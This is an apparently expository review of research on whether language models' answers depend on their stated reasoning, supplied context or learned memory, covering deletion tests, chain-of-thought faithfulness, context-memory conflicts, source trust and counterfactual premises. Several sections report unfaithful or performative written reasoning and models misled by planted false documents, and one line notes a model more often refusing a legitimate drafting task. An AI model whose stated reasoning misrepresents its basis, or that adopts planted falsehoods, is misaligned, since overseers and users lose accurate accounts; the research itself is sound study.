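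A sentence counted as needed only if every possible proof used it. For example, "Bob is green" has no proof without the rule that big people are rough. Without that rule, a theorem prover, a program that applies the rules of logic mechanically, would always answer false under the closed-world assumption, because it uses only the sentences it is given. The researchers left out theories containing "not", where deleting a sentence such as "The circuit has a switch" can make a statement true.

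When RuleTaker had first answered correctly, removing a sentence that every proof required changed its answer 81% of the time. In the other 19%, it still called the statement true. Removing an irrelevant sentence left its answer unchanged over 99% of the time. RuleTaker was right in 96.3% of trials overall, but this figure is less informative than the 81%, because most deletions removed something irrelevant and a system that always answered true would have scored about 82%.

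The same trials also make it possible to explain an answer by listing the sentences whose deletion changes it. Clark and colleagues compared these lists with the real proofs. On average, 98.7% of the listed sentences were needed, and the lists included 86.9% of the needed sentences, for an F1 score of 92.4%. The list was exactly right for more than 70% of the statements. One of the worse lists, for "The squirrel is green", had two of the five sentences the proof needs and an irrelevant rule.

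Such a list shows which sentences the model's answer depended on, so a mismatch with the proof suggests that the model wasn't following it. But the method can miss sentences the model uses. If two sentences in a knowledge store both give the Friday hours, deleting either one alone doesn't change the answer, even if the model uses both.

### High scores without the reasoning

RuleTaker may sometimes have kept its answer because it relied on something other than the proof. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that a network can score highly on logic problems by using statistical cues, without learning to reason.

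Their problems were simpler than RuleTaker's. Each gave facts about one person, such as "Alice is smart", and rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad". The researchers used BERT, the model RoBERTa is based on, and first showed that it could in principle solve the problems. They set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step of forward inference. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, so the network's size would not explain any failure after ordinary training.

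They then trained BERT on problems made in two ways. In the rules-first method, they chose facts and rules at random and worked out which statements were true. In the answers-first method, they decided at random which statements were true, then chose facts and rules to fit. Both methods could produce any problem of this kind, and the correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on which method produced it.

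| Training problems | Test problems | Accuracy at depth 0 | At depth 3 | At depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

A model trained on both kinds together did well on both, but scored only 55.2% on six-step problems generated by a slightly altered version of the answers-first method. Guessing would score about 50%.

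One cue was the number of rules. The more rules a problem has, the more conclusions follow, so a statement chosen at random is more likely to be true. Among rules-first problems with 80 rules, the answer was true 92.7% of the time. When the researchers balanced most of the training data so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

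Removing every cue was impractical because cues also work in combination. For one combination of the number of facts, number of rules and average rule length, 99.1% of the answers were true. Balancing that combination alone would have required generating more than 55 times as many problems.

A cue like this could explain why a model fails a deletion test. Deleting one needed rule hardly changes the number of rules, so a model that relied on that number would keep its answer. But Zhang and colleagues did not test RuleTaker itself, and a model that only counted rules would have changed its answer far less than 81% of the time.

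### Replies to the critique

*Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2021), co-written by one of RuleTaker's creators, had already pointed out that randomly generated theories are mostly easy, so high scores on them don't show that a model has learned a general method. Richardson and Sabharwal generated harder theories, near the point where random sets of rules go from usually consistent to usually contradictory. With more than 100,000 training examples, models scored over 90% on some of these problems. They also did far better than chance on problems larger than those in training. Richardson and Sabharwal still considered the models "far from learning robust deductive reasoning algorithms".

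Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, reproduced the failure and then tried to fix it by training a model to write the whole proof before its answer. This did not fix it, since a model trained on rules-first problems scored 84.5% on new problems of that kind but 75.2% on answers-first problems.

Their other system worked one step at a time. The network selected a rule to apply, and an ordinary program checked that the rule's conditions held and added its conclusion to the facts. The network then received the updated problem and selected another rule, repeating this until it output that the proof was finished or that no more rules applied. This system scored above 99.8% overall on every combination of training and test problems. Its rare mistakes included producing rules that weren't in the problem, such as one with "courageous" where the original had "fearless".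 The program rejected these, so every conclusion it added came from a rule in the problem.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, showed that better training can also help a network that answers directly. They paired each training problem with a nearly identical one that had the opposite answer. For example, they might make a true statement unprovable by replacing a rule with one that had the same conclusion but conditions that didn't hold. A network can't tell such a pair apart by counting rules. With this and other changes to training, direct answers became about as accurate as answers with written steps, if the network had enough layers and the problems were no deeper than those in training. On deeper problems, written steps still worked better.

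Vompa and Tammet also tested general-purpose open models with about 30 billion parameters. When these models had to answer immediately, their accuracy fell to chance on answers-first problems of two or more steps. When Qwen 3 could write out its steps, it scored above 90% on both kinds of problem. Writing out the steps improved accuracy, but this doesn't show that an answer depends on any particular step.

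### Editing the reasoning a model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Two studies from 2023 shaped how researchers test it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, which the models might not mention in their reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or corrupted it and checked whether the answer changed. The models in both studies are long out of date, but researchers still use their methods.

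Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*) edited a model's written reasoning steps so that they could predict the new answer. Each problem was a chain of two to six lookups about invented names. Suppose the context states that Dax's friend is Blick, Blick's teacher is Morv and Tarn's teacher is Pell. When asked for the teacher of Dax's friend, the model writes "Blick" as its first step and answers "Morv". The researchers would replace "Blick" with "Tarn", delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model uses the written step, it should now answer "Pell".

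Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of these edits, but this doesn't prove that the original answer came from the written step. The model may have worked out "Morv" internally and followed the text only because the edit had made the text inconsistent.

To check this, the researchers left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at the step with activity from a run in which the step was different. This produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for replacements at a random place. They concluded that editing the text overstates how much answers depend on the written steps. The difference was largest on the easiest problems, at 20 percentage points for two lookups and about 7 for six. Some of the difference may come from the replacement method itself, because replacing the activity at the original fact in the prompt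 also worked only 83% of the time.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps, especially in longer problems. Changing its internal activity produced the predicted answer 68.4% of the time with two lookups and 29.7% with six. The researchers used only runs that started with a correct answer in the right format, which excluded more than half of this model's attempts. They also note that mathematics and programming may give different results from simple lookups.

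Other studies found much smaller effects when they changed one step and kept the rest of the reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that replacing a random step with one from another problem lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, and made no measurable difference for one type of step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering a single step rarely mattered. The researchers attribute this to repetition, which lets a model recover the answer from other steps.

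These results are compatible with the much larger effect in the lookup study, where the researchers deleted everything after the edited step. If a model writes that the museum closes at nine and two lines later that seven is before closing time, changing the first line leaves the second in place. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that also removes the later steps. RuleTaker's deletion test avoided the problem differently, by counting a sentence as needed only if every proof used it. If an answer stays the same after one deletion, it may rest on a repeated step, or it may not depend on the written reasoning at all. Deleting several related steps together would help distinguish these cases.

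A single run is not conclusive, because a model can give different answers and explanations when it runs twice on the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Someone who deletes a sentence and sees the answer change should also check how often it changes with the sentence left in. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane avoided most of this variation by having the model always choose the most likely next token.

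### Predicting a model's other answers

A good explanation should also help people predict what the model will do. If a system explains that the museum is open at seven on Friday because it closes at nine on Fridays, a user should expect the system to say it is open at eight too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that every tested model's explanations helped other models predict its behavior, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

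Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation. They collected 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage, and had three small open models answer them. GPT-5-mini was given a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

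Reasoning that the model wrote before answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.5 points. Hong and Roth also tried explanations that the model had not written. They changed parts of the passage, observed the effect on the answer and reported the most influential sentence, a method similar to RuleTaker's deletion test. This raised the share by 10 to 17 points. Reporting the most influential words instead had almost no effect. Having a language model rewrite the influential parts as a fluent explanation raised the share by only about 2 points.

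Written reasoning did best on this test, but it isn't necessarily the most faithful explanation, because one model's reasoning also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other models' answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Much of the gain therefore came from information about the passage. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine. This helped GPT-5-mini correctly predict that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. The same hint would have helped predict the answer of any model that read the passage carefully, whether or not it had reasoned that way.

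### Answering from the rationale alone

A more direct way to make answers depend on the sentences shown is to hide everything else. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues tested this design in *What if you said that differently?* (2023), first presented as *Pachinko* (2023). A model reads a passage and a question and writes a rationale, a short text meant to support an answer. In a second run, the model answers using only the question and the rationale.

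The researchers tested five kinds of rationale with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, using general reading questions from Quoref and questions about medical research from PubMedQA.

| What the model answers from | Quoref, exact answers | PubMedQA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The full passage | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| Quoted sentences, with pronouns explained | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| Quoted phrases with notes | 60.3% | 70.2% |
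| A step-by-step plan | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| Smaller questions and their answers | 54.3% | 68.9% |
| A tree of yes-or-no questions | 68.6% | 46.7% |

No format was best on both Quoref and PubMedQA. Every format lowered accuracy on Quoref, by 2 to 16 points. On PubMedQA, quoted phrases with notes did slightly better than the full passage, while the tree lowered accuracy by more than 22 points.

The design also doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on the reasoning shown. The model sees the whole passage when it writes the rationale, so it can put the answer in the rationale. For a question about who revived the god Eshmun, one rationale ended by naming Astarte. The second run could simply copy the name, so it may not have used the earlier steps. Quoted sentences make this less likely, but they lower the Quoref score by 13 points. The model also keeps its parametric knowledge in the second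 run, so it could still answer correctly when the rationale leaves out a fact it needs. Deleting sentences from the rationale would show whether this happens.

Malaviya and colleagues also tested whether people could repair wrong answers by commenting on the rationale. They chose 98 Quoref questions and 111 PubMedQA questions that the system had answered incorrectly with all five formats. Reviewers could not give the answer itself, and the PubMedQA reviewers all worked in healthcare. In one case, the correct answer was the first name of a diplomat's parent, but the model had named the diplomat, so the reviewer suggested finding out who the diplomat's parent was.

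The model revised each rationale and answered again. On Quoref, this corrected 30% to 39% of the answers, depending on the format. On PubMedQA, it corrected only 9% to 20%, although 56% to 71% of the revised rationales followed the feedback. Some revised rationales also quoted text that was not in the passage. People found the quoted sentences easiest to comment on, but on Quoref their comments on that format led to the fewest corrected answers.

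In a separate study, 84 people rated how well the rationales helped them understand and trust the answers. They considered quotations from the passage and detailed reasoning the most important features. But they saw only correct answers, so the ratings don't show whether these features would help anyone notice a wrong one.

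## Does the model follow a sentence that contradicts what it learned?

RuleTaker's facts were about made-up worlds, so nothing in the model's weights could contradict "Bob is green". But most corrections contradict something the model has learned, such as the museum's old Friday hours.

### Counting which answer wins

To measure a context-memory conflict, researchers ask a model a question on its own, ask it again with a passage that gives a different answer, and count how often the model gives each answer. The passage can be as short as "The capital of France is London", an example from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026).

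A common score is the memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*:

Memorization ratio = old answers ÷ (old answers + answers from the passage)

Suppose a model keeps its old answer on 30 questions out of 100, switches to the passage's answer on 50, and gives some third answer on 20. The ratio is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. It leaves out the third answers, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a model reads its context well.

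A low ratio can also mean that the model never knew the fact. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found that small models almost never named a book's true author after a false sentence had named someone else. But most of these models couldn't name the true author without the false sentence either.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by swapping names in passages. In one passage, they changed the country on which the United States declared war in 1917 from Germany to Taiwan. When they asked who the United States fought in World War I, the model still answered "Germany". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage.

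Their main models were versions of T5, a language model, trained further to answer questions from retrieved passages. The version trained on general questions rarely gave the new answer more than half the time. It gave the old answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. Many answers matched neither the old fact nor the new one.

Larger models gave the old answer more often. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The model also learned to rely on its memory when the training passages often lacked the answer. The ratio became very small when the passages always contained it.

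Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result with eight later models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked each model questions without giving it a passage and had it write out the background to each answer. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage supporting a different answer. In one passage, Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France and had a royal palace. The researchers dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background, because the model had no firm answer to contradict.

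When the context contained two of these invented passages and no passage supporting the model's original answer, ChatGPT kept that answer only 3.7% of the time on the PopQA trivia questions, and GPT-4 did so 8.9% of the time.

Yet the same models often kept their old answers when Xie and colleagues only swapped names, as Longpre and colleagues had done. For example, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." after reading "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", where the swap had left a clue to the old answer. Since the models were the same in both cases, the coherence of the passage must explain much of the difference between the two studies. The T5 models' training on imperfect passages probably explains some of the rest.

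A person correcting a long document could miss traces of the old information, as the name-swapping program did. If the museum's page gives the new Friday hours at the top but still mentions a last tour at four "before we close", the page still partly supports the old hours.

A passage supporting the old answer made a large difference in the 2023 study. GPT-4 kept its old answer 65.4% of the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it, and 50.3% of the time when one supported it and two contradicted it. The order of the passages also mattered for some models. Google's PaLM 2 kept its old answer 38.6% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72.2% when it came last. An outdated document left in a store beside a correction can therefore undo the correction.

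Whether a model follows its context also depends on the kind of fact. Augenstein describes experiments in which models more readily accepted false context about facts that never change than new context about facts that change often. This is a problem for facts such as opening hours, which need regular updates. More encouragingly, Augenstein reports that artificial conflicts exaggerate how often models reject their context, and that such conflicts are rare in documents retrieved for real claims.

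### One document in three situations

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the older results disagree because researchers compared different situations. When a model sees one document and a question, the document's quality matters most. When the model's own answer is also in the conversation, how well the model knows the fact matters most. When the instructions name the source to use, they matter more than either.

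The experiment used 450 questions from PopQA, each paired with a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one condition, the model received only the sentence and the question. In another, it had answered the question earlier in the conversation. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model received a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

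| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When the instructions told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time.

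Familiar facts were harder to override once the model had committed to an answer. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.0% of those about the most-viewed. Merely telling GPT-5.5 in the prompt what it had answered before did not have this effect, and it followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

These figures overstate how often the models gave up something they knew. Without a document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the false sentences contradicted a guess or another wrong answer. Still, even for the most-viewed subjects, Claude and GPT-5.5 each accepted 98.7% of the lone sentences. Jeripity Venkata did not compare good passages with bad ones, so the evidence about document quality comes from the earlier studies. The results do suggest that a short, plain correction can work if nothing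 around it points to the old answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues found much less stable behavior in 31 smaller open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Their main test had 47,299 prompts, each a false sentence about a country's capital followed by a question about that capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, with many exceptions. Replacing the sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely in every model, typically by 19 percentage points.

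Seemingly trivial changes had equally large effects. Putting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate at which Pythia 2.8B gave the false answer from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered the rate by more than 25 points in some Qwen3 and Ministral models. Rephrasing the question changed one model's reliance on memory by at least 80 points. Further training after pretraining made Qwen3 models rely less on memory, but it made Ministral's instruction-following versions rely on it more.

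To find out whether their system will accept the new Friday hours, museum staff would need to test it with their own documents and the kinds of questions visitors ask, because they can't learn this from a published average.

### The same conflict in different tasks

A model should follow the context only if the task calls for it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models the same conflicts between context and memory in several tasks, such as copying a sentence from a passage, answering only from the passage, and answering only from memory. They counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it under every wording they tried and rejected the alternative.

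Some passages agreed with what the model had learned, some contradicted it plausibly and some absurdly. If a model had learned that boulders made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the cause might be Mars's gravity in a plausible passage and a dance party in an absurd one.

When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it was supposed to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd contradictions than with agreeing passages. Conflict made little difference to copying. In the other two tasks, GPT-5.2 did not fully ignore the source it was supposed to ignore.

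GPT-5.5 resisted false sentences far better in Jeripity Venkata's test when told to use its own knowledge. That test used a newer model, single sentences and an explicit warning about errors, whereas Sun and colleagues used whole passages. Sun and colleagues also chose questions with more than one answer supported by real sources, which makes a plausible contradiction unusually convincing. A model that abandoned its original answer failed the task, but its new answer may still have been correct.

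Conflict can distort the measurements too, because researchers often have a language model grade the answers. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated this, as the task required, and agreed with the answer key that toothache can be treated at home. GPT-4o, the grader, still marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

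### Heads that change roles

Whether a model answers from memory or from context depends partly on its *attention heads*, the small units that make up the attention part of each layer. Earlier researchers had sorted influential heads into "memory heads", which favor the learned answer, and "context heads", which favor the supplied one. If each head had a fixed role, engineers could make a model follow its context by switching off the memory heads.

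Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can lower the probability of a false answer in one context and raise it in another. They switched off heads one at a time in Gemma 2B, a small open model, while asking it about capitals. Switching off one head in layer 9 made the false answer 13 points more likely when the context was a single false sentence, but 17 points less likely when the context was a coherent false paragraph. Two of the four heads with the largest effect in the single-sentence test reversed in this way.

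Switching off several heads together also had unpredictable effects. With a coherent false paragraph, the model gave the true capital a probability of 3%. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 12%, and switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 14%. Changing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

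Li and colleagues also worked out on paper how one head could serve both purposes. In their two-layer model, a head in the second layer can either copy a word from the context or recall a fact about the subject. Let C₁ be the strength of its attention to the word it could copy, and C₂ the strength of its attention to the subject. C₃ and C₄ are the strengths with which it then outputs the copied word and the remembered fact. The model gives the remembered answer if:

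e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄

Suppose C₁ is 2 and the other three are 1. The left side is about 7.4 and the right side is about 2.7, so the model copies the word from the context. If C₄ rises to 3 because training stored the fact more strongly, the right side becomes about 8.2, and the model gives the remembered answer instead. Li and colleagues showed that, in a simplified setting, ordinary training produces a head like this.

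The evidence is a little clearer on where in the network the competition is settled. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied contradictions within a model's own weights and located them in the last few layers. They found no single circuit that handles all conflicts, and changing individual heads worked less well on real conflicts than on artificial ones.

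### Making models rely more on the context

Longpre and colleagues reduced their models' reliance on memorized answers by adding passages with swapped names to the training data, with the new name as the correct answer. On questions from the training set, the memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered news questions, which the model had not trained on, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%. Accuracy on the unaltered training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, presumably because the model could no longer rely on memorized answers.

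Other methods don't change the model's weights. *Context-aware decoding* compares the model's predictions with and without the context and favors the answers that the context made more likely. In one version, an answer's score is the square of its probability with the context, divided by its probability without it. Suppose a model gives "five" a probability of 0.5 and "nine" 0.4 with the museum's new page in its context, and 0.8 and 0.05 without the page. "Five" scores 0.5² ÷ 0.8, or about 0.3, and "nine" scores 0.4² ÷ 0.05, or 3.2. The model then answers "nine", although "five" had the higher probability even with the page in context.

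Li and colleagues developed a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice". It uses a few examples to find heads that push the answer in the same direction in every kind of conflict they tested. The model runs once undisturbed while JuICE records the output of these heads. In a second run, JuICE adds scaled copies of the recorded outputs. Because the recordings come from an undisturbed run, changes to early heads don't distort them. This table shows how often three models gave the answer that the context called for, averaged over five tests:

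| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 34.9% | 43.4% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 47.4% | 39.5% | 46.9% |
| Context-aware decoding | 51.1% | 41.4% | 51.2% |
| Removing memory heads | 60.0% | 51.9% | 55.6% |
| JuICE | 66.2% | 66.6% | 66.8% |

The instruction had little effect here because these were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In Jeripity Venkata's test of newer models, telling them to use only the document made them do so every time. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage also strengthened reliance on the context, about as much as adding a carefully written explanation, or more. In a broader comparison that Augenstein describes, no method was clearly the best.

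JuICE can also make a model favor what it learned over the context. When Gemma 2B read a coherent false paragraph, it gave the true answer 0.2% of the time, and JuICE raised this to 73.4%. But someone has to decide in advance whether to trust the context or the model's memory more.

### Easy to correct, easy to mislead

A model may be unable to tell a true correction from a false claim, since both contradict what it learned. If it follows every sentence it reads, the museum's staff can easily correct it, but anyone else who gets a sentence into its context can change its answers too. A model that always answers from memory ignores false claims and corrections alike. Xie and colleagues warned that the receptiveness they had found also made models easy to deceive.

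Whether a model should follow the sentence or its memory depends on how reliable the sentences are. Suppose the museum's store is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements with the model. A model that always follows the store gets 95 right, and one that always relies on memory gets at most 5. If the sentences instead come from the open web and are right in only 40 of 100 disagreements, following them gives 40 right answers, while memory could give as many as 60. Training a model to follow its context more often therefore helps with the museum's store but may reduce accuracy with text from the web.

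Judging a sentence by its plausibility helps only a little, because someone who wants to mislead the model can write a plausible falsehood, and a true correction can be surprising. The T5 models did ignore some obvious nonsense, keeping the old answer at least 83% of the time when a name replaced a date or number. GPT-5.2 also resisted absurd passages much better than plausible ones.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on plausible falsehoods. They chose 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They had a language model write documents supporting a wrong answer to each question. In a multiple-choice test, the models as a group chose the answers the documents supported in most cases. The psychology documents misled them most.

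An instruction can change how much a model relies on a document rather than on what it learned. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge, but hasn't tested this against deliberate attacks. The instruction would protect a model's false beliefs as well as its true ones. If the document had contained the museum's real new hours, a model told to trust its own knowledge might have rejected those too.

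### Whose sentences should count

A system could instead give more weight to some sources than to others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) examined which sources 13 open models already favor. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or thing, for example someone's nationality. They measured how likely the model was to choose each answer, then attributed the tables to different sources and measured again. If the probability of an answer rose from 50% to 70%, the source preference was 20 percentage points.

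The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Asking a model which source it finds more credible does not reliably reveal its preferences. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the model had shown when choosing between the tables.

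This ranking was easy to overturn, because repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse a model's choice. Schuster and colleagues trained models to resist repetition, which reduced its effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. But all the facts were fictional, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trusted source could overcome a belief a model already holds.

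Source labels must also be reliable to be useful. Someone who can put a false sentence on a web page can put "Official notice from the city" above it. The museum's system would have to attach the labels itself, using a record of who wrote each sentence, and give no extra weight to claims of authority within the text.

When the source doesn't settle which answer is right, a model can report the disagreement. It could say that the supplied page gives nine o'clock but that it had learned five, and suggest checking. A visitor would get the new hours if the correction was true and a warning if it was false. Luo and colleagues argue that studies should measure whether models report such disagreements, as well as which answer they give.

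Every prompt in the multiple-choice test contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. In a second test, the researchers put the false documents into realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible, which users are least likely to question. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error more often than the others, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. The models also occasionally flagged a conflict when the document was correct, so a warning doesn't prove that a document is wrong.

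In the multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave with the answer. Many chat programs hide that reasoning by default, so users may not see that the model had detected a conflict.

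## Can a model reason from a premise it knows to be false?

Someone who types "The museum closes at six on Fridays" may be correcting the system or wondering what would happen if the museum changed its hours. A correction should last, but a counterfactual premise should apply to only one question and leave every fact it doesn't affect as it is in the real world.

Accepting a premise as a correction and merely supposing it can also lead to different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) compares two sentences about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody certainly did. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald seems to have acted alone. A system that accepts "Oswald didn't kill Kennedy" as a correction still has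 good evidence of the killing, so it should conclude that there was another killer. If the system only supposes that Oswald didn't do it, it should conclude that nobody would have killed Kennedy that day.

### Which facts stay the same

The best-known account of such suppositions, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. In the usual version, given in Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, "if p had been true, q would have been true" holds if q is true in all the p-worlds closest to the actual one. Suppose the museum closed at five last Friday and a visitor who came at seven found the doors locked. She would have got in if it had stayed open until nine, because in the closest worlds where it does, she still comes at seven with money for a ticket. Worlds where the museum stays open but a burst pipe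 floods the entrance are further away, because they change something that the premise gives no reason to change.

In elementary logic, by contrast, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) gives an example of a Qwen3 model using this rule. The model reasoned that "If the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece" must be true because the Eiffel Tower is not in London. The rule would also make the sentence true if "Greece" were replaced with "Peru", so it can't separate good answers to what-if questions from bad ones. On the closest-world account, moving the tower has no effect on where Socrates was born.

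It is hard to say in general which worlds are closest. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the example of a dry match that nobody strikes. It would have lit if someone had struck it, but only because there was oxygen in the room. So the supposition has to keep the oxygen but drop the fact that the match never lit. The answer also depends on context. If we suppose that Caesar commanded in the Korean War, we might conclude that he would have used the atom bomb when we are discussing his ruthlessness, but catapults when we are discussing his weapons. Adding to a premise can also reverse the answer. The match would not have lit if someone had struck it in a room without oxygen. A system therefore can't save a conclusion drawn from one premise and reuse it when more is added to that premise.

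There is a more exact procedure when an equation describes how one thing causes another. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, take it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a museum gets 100 visitors for each hour it is open, plus or minus an amount u that depends on the weather and other conditions:

visitors = 100 × hours + u

Last Friday it opened for 7 hours and had 650 visitors. To find out how many would have come if it had opened for 11 hours:

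1. Work out u from what happened: 650 − 700 = −50.
2. Replace 7 hours with 11.
3. Calculate again with the same u: 1,100 − 50 = 1,050.

An answer of 1,100 would leave out whatever kept people away that day. Miller and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on number problems like this one, and the networks learned to solve them without being given the equation. Ordinary questions are harder because nobody has listed the causes or said which to hold fixed.

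### Overriding one fact while recalling another

When Clark and colleagues had a model suppose that plastic is a metal, every fact it needed was in the context. Most what-if questions give only the false premise and leave the rest to the model's memory. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use the example of which country the Eiffel Tower would stand in if Paris were in Italy. The answer takes two steps:

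1. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model has to recall this.
2. Paris is in Italy. The premise supplies this, and the model has to use it in place of what it learned.

A model that ignores the premise fails at the second step and answers "France". If it instead stops using its memory, it fails at the first step, because the question doesn't say that the tower is in Paris. Yamin and colleagues therefore think that methods that force a model to follow its context are poorly suited to counterfactual questions.

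A model can also get some of these questions right by using a shortcut. The table compares a model that ignores every premise with one that repeats the last place named in the premise.

| Question | Correct answer | Ignoring the premise | Repeating the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | Italy | France | Italy |
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | French | Spain |
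| If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | France | Canada |

The Spanish question reverses the order, so the model uses the premise at the first step and then has to remember what language people speak in Spain. The premise about New York is irrelevant, so the model should answer entirely from memory. A model that did no reasoning would get full marks on a test made up only of questions like the first.

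Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50%. Each prompt contained one causal link for the model to assume and a question about another.

| Effect of the premise | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known link | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
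| Adds a new link | Excessive rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts a known link | Excessive rain makes deserts expand | Does excessive rain help cacti grow? | Near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not solve the problem. Finetuning it on 160 worked examples raised accuracy on new links to about 90% but helped only slightly with contradictions.

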